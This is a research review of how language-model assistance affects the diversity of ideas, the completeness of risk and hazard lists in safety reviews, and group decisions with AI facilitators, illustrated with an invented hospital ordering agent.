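In the best-known early experiment, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one plot idea or for up to five. Evaluators judged the assisted stories more novel, and writers who were less creative to begin with gained most, as Doshi and Hauser recall in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). But the assisted stories were also more alike.

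The increase in similarity was small on the scale they used. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reproduces the figures. Each story's similarity to its group's average was about 90.0 out of 100 for people working alone, 90.8 with one AI plot idea and 90.7 with up to five. Short adventure stories are similar no matter who writes them, so the score has little room to rise.

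Wan and Kalman also point out that the plot ideas came from identical prompts. When they ran one such prompt 30 times, the plots were clearly alike, with an average similarity of 91. The experiment therefore resembles a team whose chair sends everybody the same list from one model, and it is weaker evidence about specialists who each question a model in their own way.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-analysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung in which each participant submitted one idea for a gift, a toy or a new use for a household object. ChatGPT had raised the average creativity of single ideas. But when Meincke and his colleagues looked at the whole pool, the ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

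One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the authors' research centre, the Mack Institute, 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all different.

*A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the toy task is the most extreme example and that the original experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5 but still fell far short of people. It also reports that participants who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. Outside help alone therefore does not seem to make ideas more alike. Search results send different people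 to different pages, whereas the ChatGPT users all got their help from one source.

### Why two reviews disagree about the size of the effect

Two research teams have pooled the experiments and reached quite different averages. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) reports a large loss of diversity when people work with AI (*g* = −0.86). De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) describes the effect as small. A conference version of their review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.33.

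Both letters stand for the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and *g* includes a correction for small samples. The signs differ only because one review measures diversity and the other measures similarity. If the scores follow a bell curve, the larger figure means that a typical AI-assisted result is less diverse than about 81 per cent of unaided results. The smaller figure corresponds to 63 per cent, and 50 per cent would mean no effect.

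Holzner and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, but only four, with six experiments and 1,017 people, measured diversity. The tasks were mostly stories, research proposals and business ideas. One of the four studies seems to compare people's stories with stories by models, not with stories people wrote with help. The six results vary so much that the 95 per cent confidence interval for their average runs from −1.33 to −0.40. One extreme result inflates the average, which shrinks to −0.66 without it.

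De Rooij and Biskjaer searched until early 2026 and found 19 studies with 61 measured effects. According to Dolan's (2026) *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the studies covered writing, idea generation, visual art and very open exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. They also included comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after the tools became common, which showed a small loss of diversity. In some studies, experts rated how varied the meanings were. If embeddings exaggerate the gap, as Deng and colleagues found, using a mixture of measures would lower the average.

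The smaller figure is the better general summary because it draws on many more results, while the larger one depends on a handful of tasks. But it may understate the effect for a risk team. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest homogenization when people generated ideas within limits, such as ways to improve public transport, and less in the open exercises. Listing the risks of an ordering agent is much more like the transport task. The system has known parts, the answers have to make sense, and a plausible list from a model is easy to accept.

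AI suggestions may reduce the diversity of ideas less when a task is very tightly limited. One of the experiments that Meincke and his colleagues re-analysed showed no clear loss of diversity, possibly because the task left little room for variation even without ChatGPT. The effect may be strongest for well-defined problems with many possible answers, which describes most safety reviews.

Overlap between lists is also less of a fault in risk analysis than in toy design. Six competent specialists should all mention a drug running out, and a model that reminds the two who forgot has done them a service. The studies cannot separate this useful agreement from the harmful kind, because toys and stories have no set of right answers that a pool could miss. A team can separate them by asking which scenarios have disappeared, and the average similarity of its lists will not tell it that. (Evidence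 from risk workshops bears more directly on what such lists leave out.)

### When AI widens the range of ideas

In one large experiment, AI ideas made the pool of ideas more diverse. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 844 volunteers submitted 3,414 creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, participants read and ranked a set of example ideas. In the comparison group, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

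Participants' answers then became examples for later participants, in chains of 20. In the comparison group, the ideas grew more alike as the chain went on. When participants saw many AI examples, the ideas did not grow more alike, and the whole pool was moderately more diverse, whether or not the examples were labeled. A few AI examples made little or no difference. The AI examples did not make individual answers more creative, whether participants saw few or many.

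This seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser, but they compared AI users with people who wrote alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI users with people who had just read six other people's ideas and whose own ideas were already becoming more alike. A model can make independent ideas more alike and still add variety to a group that keeps repeating itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that groups in that situation could use off-the-shelf models as a source of ideas to counter groupthink.

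The participants also only read AI ideas and did not request them or develop them with the model. This is more like a chair reading out ten extra scenarios late in a meeting than a specialist drafting a list in a chat window. The task was open-ended, and homogenization is weaker in such tasks, so the result may not fully apply to a safety review. It is still a reason to introduce the model's list once the discussion starts repeating itself, and to keep it out of the private work beforehand.

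A field experiment among professionals shows a different benefit. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues held one-day workshops at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The journal version covers 791 employees, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI, to develop products for real needs of their business units. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side.

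Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI. Individuals with AI also matched the quality of pairs without it. If the invented hospital could spare only its engineer for the review, a model might well suggest some of the problems with wards and supplies that an engineer would overlook.

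When all six specialists are present, the same balance makes their lists more alike. The engineer's list now includes general points about nursing, and the nurse's includes general points about software. Each list covers more, but the two differ less, as in the table of invented figures. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that AI raised the quality of ideas while preserving the variance in outcomes. However, that variance measures differences in quality, and proposals of very different quality can still overlap in content. The benefit of AI is therefore clearest where the team lacks a profession, and doubtful where a colleague can supply the specific knowledge that the model replaces with a general version.

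### Own ideas first

The simplest remedy is for specialists to write their lists before they consult the model. In the invented example, the team would then keep all 20 of its own scenarios and add the model's three new ones, for a total of 23. Meincke recommends starting with human ideas, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but the study with Nave and Terwiesch did not test that order.

In an experiment by Chen and Chan, which Wan and Kalman summarise, the similarity of advertising texts rose by 60 per cent when AI wrote them for people and by 32 per cent when people used AI to review their own. Using the model later in the process seems to have halved the effect. However, reviewing a text encourages people to change it, whereas a team can leave its first lists untouched and only add to them.

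*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same order. Research on group problem-solving suggests that teams do better when they temporarily protect a range of independent solutions from early convergence, for instance by limiting contact between subgroups. A model that all members consult removes that protection because it connects them all to the same persuasive source.

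Writing down ideas before consulting a model may do less to keep them varied among people who use a model every day. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day laboratory experiment with a follow-up 30 days later. Participants lost their boost in creativity once they no longer had ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that this similarity carries over to later tasks, though based on few studies. If the effect is real, a specialist who lists risks without a model may still produce a list that resembles the model's.

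### Several models

Meincke also advises mixing the output of as many as five models. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because models from different companies give similar answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people three verbal creativity tests, which asked them to list unusual uses for objects, follow chains of associations, and name ten nouns as unrelated as possible. Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but on all three tests the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. Answers from models made by the same company were the most alike.

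*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that different leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The Decoder, a news site, cites an 82 per cent overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from different Chinese companies. Nobody knows exactly why, but possible causes include shared training data, training on other models' output and similar tuning.

A second company's model should still add more than a second session with the first, given how alike models from one company are. But no experiment here measured how many distinct ideas a team gains from five models, and five similar lists could persuade a team that it has covered everything. (The same resemblance weakens an average of several models' forecasts.)

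### Varied prompts and assigned viewpoints

Changes to the prompt have the best evidence, though some obvious ones don't work. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and creative, which slightly improved individual answers but left them as alike as before. They also raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random. The answers became more varied but soon turned into nonsense.

AI suggestions vary more when the model is asked for them in stages. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them into full ideas. Across 83 sessions, this raised the number of distinct combinations from 85 to 152, while 83 people produced 196. A comparable procedure did not raise the number for human participants, who produced 184. People seem to find it hard to leave a line of thought on instruction, so a chair should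 not expect much from telling the specialists to "think differently".

Assigned viewpoints, or personas, reduce this similarity from the start by giving each session a different character to answer as. Deng and colleagues tried 99 creative fitness entrepreneurs and 99 ordinary characters drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The entrepreneurs raised the number of combinations from 89 to 164, while the ordinary characters raised it to 208, the same number that humans produced. Famous innovators probably lie close together in the model's training text, so naming a different one in each session does not make the sessions very different.

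A persona also limits the range of ideas within a session, and sessions with ordinary characters added new categories more slowly. Asking in stages made up for this. The two methods together produced 240 combinations across 83 sessions, 22 per cent more than the people did. The ranking was the same with newer models from Google and OpenAI, although the lead of ordinary characters over famous ones was smaller in GPT-5.6.

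Those figures describe what models produce, and people may still respond to varied suggestions in similar ways. Wan and Kalman tested whether they do. They had GPT-4o write 300 story plots as ten different characters, then asked 97 people to write stories, 65 with access to one plot or up to five and 32 without help. The assisted stories were no more alike than the unaided ones. In one analysis, stories written with access to a single plot were more varied than the unaided ones, but a more cautious analysis did not confirm this. With only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of diversity, and Wan and Kalman call it a proof of concept.

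The risk manager could run separate sessions on the ordering agent, with the model answering as a different person in each: a night nurse on an understaffed ward, a warehouse clerk at the supplier, a patient's relative and a thief who wants to divert opioids. Deng and colleagues suggest judging such a set by how widely its first ideas differ rather than by how lifelike the characters are. They describe a persona as a cue that makes the model draw on a different part of its training text, without giving it a person's abilities. A model answering as a night nurse can use what people have written about night nurses, but it has no record of how staff on this ward set their infusion pumps unless the nurse on the team supplies it.

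## What AI adds to a team's list of risks, and what the list still misses

Experiments in which people brainstorm ideas for toys or stories cannot show which dangers a risk team would miss. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) comes closest to testing such a team. In its ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and proposed safeguards. Five of the ten teams could use a language model.

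### Ten workshops with and without AI

Six teams assessed a companion chatbot that offers emotional support, and four assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Each team had four to seven members, who imagined they worked for the company developing the product. Each session lasted an hour and 45 minutes.

Most teams used one of two structured methods. One was the Futures Wheel, which starts with a statement in the middle of a board, here that the product has become mainstream. The team asks what would happen next, writes the answers in a ring around the statement, then asks the same question about each answer until there are three rings. The team adds an effect to the first ring only if every member finds it plausible. This keeps out silly entries, but it also lets any member veto a danger that only one colleague understands. In the invented hospital,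 an engineer who had never worked on a ward could block the nurse's point about infusion pumps.

In Empathy Mapping, the team chooses two people the product would affect, one who is easy to relate to and one who is not. The team writes down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel, then uses the answers to identify benefits and risks. Two of the chatbot teams, one with AI and one without, used a blank board and no set method.

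The AI tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was a panel beside an online whiteboard. Members could ask it for a complete risk, a hint of three to five words about a gap on the board, or real incidents like the ones they were discussing. It could also sort their notes into groups. An earlier version had posted its own ideas every few minutes, which test participants found intrusive, so the final version responded only when asked. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it.

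Five raters then scored every entry for qualities such as plausibility, likelihood, severity and novelty. Govers and colleagues drew the raters from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. The raters were reasonable judges of a chatbot, but they didn't have to know about kidney transplants to be selected.

### Few of the extra entries were risks

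The counts below add up all the teams in each condition.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI produced 48 per cent more entries for the chatbot. Only 16 of the 79 extra entries were risks, a rise of 20 per cent in the number of risks. For the kidney system, the paper reports 22 per cent more entries, but by its own counts the total rose by 41 per cent, from 98 to 138. Only the benefits rose by 22 per cent. Risks rose by 10 per cent, from 42 to 46.

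Even those four extra risks may not be due to the AI. The two kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total and the two without had 11, so the AI teams listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). The number of ideas does not grow in proportion to team size, so this does not show that the AI held anyone back, but it does make a gap of four weak evidence that the AI helped. There was also only one team for each combination of product, method and condition, so a single talkative group could have shifted any of these figures.

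The raters judged the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), more likely and more severe. Novelty ratings were nearly the same (1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale). For the kidney system, the raters judged the risks from AI-assisted teams more specific to the product, but the other ratings hardly differed.

Higher average plausibility doesn't necessarily make a list of risks better, because a team that thinks several steps ahead may score lower. In the Futures Wheel sessions, plausibility fell as teams looked further ahead, from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.32 in the third for the chatbot, and from 3.79 to 2.72 for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues also noticed that people's own risks were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model itself might do wrong. They based this on reading the entries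 rather than on a blind count, but it fits the double dose in the hospital, which requires a combination of a supplier, a piece of software and a ward habit.

The choice of method affected plausibility scores about as much as whether a team used AI. Chatbot risks from Empathy Mapping scored 4.03 for plausibility, and those from the blank board scored 3.72. A hospital without an approved model could get some of the benefit by using a better worksheet.

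The number of risks that every team missed is unknown, because there was no full list to compare with. Some of the 16 extra chatbot risks may be dangers that the other teams overlooked, and some may be more specific versions of dangers they had already listed. Participants signed up as individuals, so the teams had no established chair whom members might fear to contradict.

### Insight or false comfort

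After the workshops on the chatbot, members of the AI teams felt more confident about doing a risk assessment (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5) and less anxious about the product (1.77 against 2.47). They were also more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. The kidney teams showed no clear difference on any of these measures.

The calmer mood may have been justified. The AI teams had 78 safeguards for their risks, compared with 54 without AI, and a risk is less frightening when there is a safeguard against it. One participant no longer saw the risks as "unmanageable or insurmountable". Confidence also did not rise for the kidney system, where the AI had done little to improve the quality of the entries. This is what one would expect if people were responding to real help.

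But nobody had tested the safeguards. The AI teams listed more harms than the others, yet came out more willing to recommend the product. One team's reason was that the product's engineers seemed to be trying hard. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), a report on AI and sustainability, draws on work by Messeri and Crockett to warn of "illusions of understanding", in which AI leaves people believing they understand more than they do. A long board of neatly grouped harms could easily have that effect. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

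Govers and colleagues measured teams' confidence and output but had no known set of dangers to check the lists against, so they could not tell whether the more confident teams had missed fewer dangers or were falsely reassured. Until researchers run that check, a chair should not take a team's relief at the end of an AI-assisted session as a sign that the list is complete.

### What models found that experts had not listed

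Engineers usually list hazards using a structured method. A standard one is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a process step by step and writes down how each step could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried to extend two earlier analyses of software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had listed 68 possible failures in the first analysis and 290 in the second. A new team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers then questioned four language models, with each member choosing a model and writing the prompts. Some members gave the model the software's user manual, and others asked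 about particular areas such as data handling.

The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 failures that the earlier analyses had not listed. Nearly half of the relevant suggestions were duplicates, although the members had used different models and prompts.

Most of the 79 failures were minor. Their average risk priority number was 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned people's duties: users skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it, everyone leaves the checking to someone else, and nobody has the job of checking the outlines of organs and tumours. Two groups of hospital users in South Africa found these failures plausible, though they said their own procedures guarded against them.

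So the models added failures in an area that the experts had covered thinly. The highest-ranked one is only partly new, because the earlier list already contained "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count the new entry separately because it has a different cause. The study also had no comparison group. Six colleagues who spent the same hours with the manual and no AI might have found new failures too, since a third look at any system usually finds something.

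One suggestion the team rejected as not meaningful was "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions". The phrase is vague for an engineering worksheet, but it fairly describes Schlesinger's silence in the meetings about the Bay of Pigs, and a more specific version ("the night nurse notices an unusual package but does not ring the pharmacist") would be a good scenario. A chair could ask for a rewrite before agreeing to drop such an entry.

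### What models left out or got wrong

Nair and colleagues do not report how many of the 290 failures identified by the experts the models missed, and such a comparison is hard to find elsewhere. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, give some examples of what a model can miss. In November 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, analyse six consumer products, and 13 product-safety professionals assessed the results. In 79 per cent of assessments, the professionals rated the list of failures good or better for completeness. Several were surprised by how much it contained, including failures of the safety devices themselves. Yet the list for fire extinguishers omitted the pressure vessel, which is so critical that an outside body must regularly inspect it.

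Another professional complained that the advice on hammers would apply equally well to a steak, a car or an aeroplane. Newer models write far more specific answers, but the team still has to supply local details.

In August 2026, for *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the ten main risks of AI in this field, which uses instruments to examine and treat the lungs. The 50 answers fell into eight areas, five of which appeared in every model's answers. Every model's top two risks came from the same two areas, technical errors by the AI and excessive trust in it.

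In an earlier survey of 118 lung specialists by the same researchers, 89 per cent called the loss of skills through reliance on AI a top priority for research. All five models listed it, but none ranked it higher than third. The comparison is rough because the specialists rated a statement they were given, while the models ranked ten risks of their own. Still, a team that kept only the top two entries from each model would have missed the danger that worried practitioners most. No model listed dependence on a single supplier, patients' consent or patients' own use of chatbots as a separate area. Better-known topics may have filled the ten places on each list, so a team should ask for long lists and be cautious about cutting them by rank.

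Using several models helped a little. Claude's list lacked two of the eight areas and DeepSeek's lacked one, but the five lists together covered all eight. The five models' agreement is still poor evidence that they found the right risks, because Marchi and Corbetta point out that the models' training texts probably overlap.

AI can also produce a risk analysis that looks plausible but is wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts use a diagram of a chemical plant to work out what would happen if, say, a pipe carried too much, too little or nothing. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave one such diagram to four models of the GPT-4o generation. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid.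 Most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures for staff to follow.

Tests of a third method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), gave similar results. Analysts using STPA examine the commands that people and machines give each other and identify when each command would be unsafe. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it with ChatGPT to a car's emergency brake and to the management of electricity demand. They judged the model inadequate without human intervention but thought that, with careful design, it might outperform experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) still found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each did the analysis alone.

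Security specialists do related work called threat modelling, in which they list the ways an attacker could harm a system. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models on threats to 5G phone networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable use. The task was to put threats into standard categories, so the results give little evidence about whether a model would notice an attack that specialists had missed.

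Most of these studies tested a model working alone, so they did not measure how its output affects the people who read it. The models were often old, which makes the error rates a poor guide to current ones.

### How a partial list can narrow the search

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of that effect. A model's list sets the categories in which engineers look for hazards, and checking its entries takes time they could have spent searching for others. Engineers who do find a new hazard may doubt it because it isn't on the list. Managers who have seen a model produce a draft in minutes may also cut the hours for the whole job. Siddique argues that these losses multiply.

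Invented figures can show what happens if these effects multiply. Suppose the nurse, working alone, has a 50 per cent chance of finding a given danger, and the model has a 60 per cent chance. If they work separately and their misses are independent, their combined list will contain the danger 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose the nurse reads the model's list first, and the narrower categories, the checking and the self-doubt each multiply the nurse's chance by 0.8. The nurse's chance falls to 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26 per cent, and the combined chance falls to about 70 per cent.

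The result is still better than the nurse's 50 per cent without AI, so a hospital could be pleased with the tool and never notice the lost ten points. If the model found fewer than about a third of the dangers, reading its list first would be worse than having no model. So the model's quality matters on these figures, although Siddique holds that the outcome depends entirely on how people use it.

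No experiment supports the theory. Siddique estimated that engineers who review a model's list spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking it, but did not measure this. The practical advice, that people and the model should do their analyses separately and then combine them, agrees with the evidence on sealed answers in diagnosis.

### Scenarios that repeat the prompt

Some teams want a few detailed scenarios instead of a list of failures, and a model can write such scenarios quickly. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes simulated experts that produce a consistent set of energy scenarios in days, while a human panel needs months. This speed lets a team redo the exercise when conditions change, but the scenarios may still contain nothing that the team had not put into the prompt.

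In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (revised in 2026), Soleimani tested this for economic crises. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, wrote scenarios of the kind banks use to see whether they would survive a recession. The scenarios covered seven large economies and were generated from 30 versions of the prompt, with and without recent news. Over several runs, 2,420 scenarios passed the checks for format and plausibility.

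The wording of the prompt explained more of the variation in severity than the country, the news or any other factor. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges from the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna's recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder. How grave a scenario sounded was only weakly related to how bad its numbers were. Soleimani concludes that people should set the severity themselves and use the model to write the story and identify the industries it would affect.

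In the hospital, a risk manager who asks for "disruptions lasting one to three days" will probably get them, and may then cite the scenarios as evidence that disruptions last one to three days. If the six specialists all receive the same prompt, they will also appear to agree on it. The manager can guard against this by running the prompt again without the range and comparing the answers. (Models' severity scores have further problems of their own.)

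A program without a language model can search more evenly. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that workshops typically produce three to five scenarios. Its program uses written rules about who can do what to whom to find every outcome that a set number of events can reach. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar ones have no advantage. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program placed five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war in at least one scenario. These included all three wars that broke out among the six by January 2026. A similar exercise on shipping found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

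This is a real test of completeness because it compares a set of scenarios with what happened next. The test is lenient, though, because the researchers published their rules after the events, and people who know the outcome will find it hard not to write rules that allow it. A language model has the same advantage if its training text covers the period. The program is also limited to what its rules describe. If the rules omit infusion pumps, for example, it cannot produce a scenario that leads to a double dose, no matter how many events it includes.

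### Estimating how many risks are missing

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a team needs a systematic method to be highly certain it has missed nothing significant. If the team makes a table of every command the ordering agent can give and every way each command could be wrong, an empty cell shows that nobody has considered that case. But the table cannot show what is missing from the diagram the team used to build it.

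Capture–recapture estimates the number of missing risks from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A risk team can split into two halves that work separately on the same system. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ risks, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

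Suppose one half of the team finds 20 risks and the other finds 18, with 9 in common. The second half has found 9 of the first half's 20, or 45 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the other risks, its 18 are 45 per cent of the total, so the total is 18 / 0.45 = 40. Together the halves have found 20 + 18 − 9 = 29 different risks, so about 11 are missing.

The calculation assumes that a risk on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both halves use the same model, because they copy the same suggestions. The table below compares three invented cases, each with a true total of 40 risks.

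| | No AI | Both halves use the same model | Only the second half uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half finds | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Second half finds | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| In common | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Different risks found | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 33 | 40 |
| Seem to be missing | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Really missing | 11 | 10 | 8 |

When both halves of the team use the model, each finds four more risks than before, but the team as a whole gains only one. The estimate of how many risks are missing drops from 11 to 3, although 10 are still missing, so a team relying on that estimate would think it could nearly stop looking.

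Even without AI, the estimate tends to be too low, because some risks are easier to find than others. If each half-team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of 20 obvious risks, and a 20 per cent chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones, each half will find 20 on average, with about 14 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 29 instead of 40. But if all the clinicians are in one half and all the technical staff in the other, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

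The numbers are also small. With one more risk in common in the first case, the estimate would be 36, and with one fewer it would be 45. Deciding whether "wrong strength" and "wrong package size" are the same scenario can therefore change the estimate considerably. A sensible team would keep looking for risks if the estimate is high, and would not be much reassured by a low one.

### A half-team without AI, planted hazards and incident records

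Letting only one half of the team use the model largely corrects the estimate. In the last column of the table, the two lists overlap only as much as they would by chance, so the formula gives the right total. The team also finds 32 risks, more than in either of the other cases, because one half still searches in its own way. Real lists would share more of the obvious risks, so the estimate would again be somewhat low, but suggestions copied from the model would no longer inflate the overlap.

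The drawback of splitting the team is that the two halves will have different expertise. The hospital's six specialists include only one nurse and one pharmacist, and the half without the nurse will probably miss the pumps whether or not it uses a model.

The risk manager can estimate the total number of hazards without splitting the team by planting some known ones in the case file before the review, such as a clause in the supplier's contract that permits substitutions without notice. If the team finds 7 of 10 planted hazards and 28 real ones, it has probably found about 70 per cent of the real ones too, which suggests a total of 28 / 0.7 = 40 real hazards.

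The estimate is reliable only if the planted hazards resemble real ones. If the manager takes them from published accidents, a model may recognise them at once. A team that found 9 of 10 this way, along with 30 real risks, would estimate a total of about 33 real risks and be as falsely reassured as the two halves that shared a model. Unpublished near misses from the hospital's own wards are better, because neither a model nor a textbook contains them. The manager must also remove every planted hazard afterwards, or someone may act on it.

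A hospital can also compare its list with what actually goes wrong. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), a team of seven at a British radiotherapy centre identified 36 ways lung treatment could fail. The researchers then related these to the radiation incidents staff had reported over two years. Incidents that match nothing on the list are failures the team did not think of, whether or not it used AI.

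A new system has no incidents yet, and other organisations seldom share theirs, which Siddique attributes to worries about liability and intellectual property. The hospital could let the ordering agent propose orders for a month while the pharmacist continues to place them, then compare the agent's mistakes with the team's list of risks. This trial would reveal frequent errors, but a failure with a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year would have less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in that month.

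## AI as facilitator or teammate in the discussion

Once the hospital team has a list of scenarios, its six members have to discuss it, and they have not yet shared much of what they know about each danger. A language model can act as a facilitator or a teammate at this stage. A facilitator sums up what people have said, invites quiet members to speak and points out alternatives, but leaves the facts and the judgement to the team. A teammate contributes its own facts and opinions.

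The roles overlap in practice, since a summary always leaves something out and an argument for a neglected option sounds much like an opinion. But they can fail in different ways, because a facilitator can only work with what the members know, while a teammate can be wrong about the ordering agent itself.

### A facilitator without the answer

Córdova and colleagues tested a facilitator of this kind. Their model raised the share of three-person groups agreeing on the right job candidate from about a third to more than half. In their hidden profile, each candidate for a university post had ten ratings, on things such as teaching and citations. All three members saw the same four ratings, and each saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. Before the discussion, the ratings one member saw favoured the best candidate,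 and those seen by each of the other two favoured a different rival.

A third of the groups talked without AI. In another third, a model posted messages that the whole group could read. In the rest, each member had an assistant whose messages nobody else saw.

The system checked the chat every ten seconds. If anyone had written something new, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. If the best score was above 70, it wrote a message of no more than 75 words, which the system discarded if someone had posted in the meantime.

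The model could summarise the ratings mentioned so far, or send a friendly prompt to someone who had contributed little. If the group was agreeing quickly without objections, it could also name the emerging favourite and argue for a rival option. Nearly all participants saw a summary, while 56 per cent of those with a private assistant and 76 per cent of those with a public one saw a counterargument.

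GPT-5 had no access to the ratings, but the public version had a list of the subjects each member had information about, which is more than an outside facilitator usually has. A hospital could supply a similar list by telling the model that the pharmacist deals with suppliers and the engineer with software.

Groups made the correct decision equally often with public and private messages. Groups with the public facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's six privately held ratings, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Private assistants did not clearly increase this number, but groups that had them repeated commonly known facts about half as often.

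### More agreement, right and wrong

Whether the extra messages of agreement in the facilitated groups were a sign of groupthink depends partly on how often groups agreed on a wrong candidate. Córdova and colleagues do not report that number, but it can be calculated from their other results. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private assistants as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with the public facilitator. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios fit 23 unanimous groups without AI (23/23 = 1), 37 with private assistants (37/9 = 4.11) and 38 with the public facilitator (38/8 = 4.75). Subtracting the groups that agreed on the correct candidate from these totals gives the number that agreed on a wrong one.

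| Vote | No AI | Private assistants | Public facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

With AI, the share of groups that agreed unanimously on a wrong candidate rose from 17 per cent to 25 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unanimous agreement on the right candidate rose much more, accounting for about three-quarters of the additional agreement. Among unanimous groups, 35 per cent were wrong without AI and 31 per cent with it, so unanimity alone was about as reliable a sign of a correct choice in either case.

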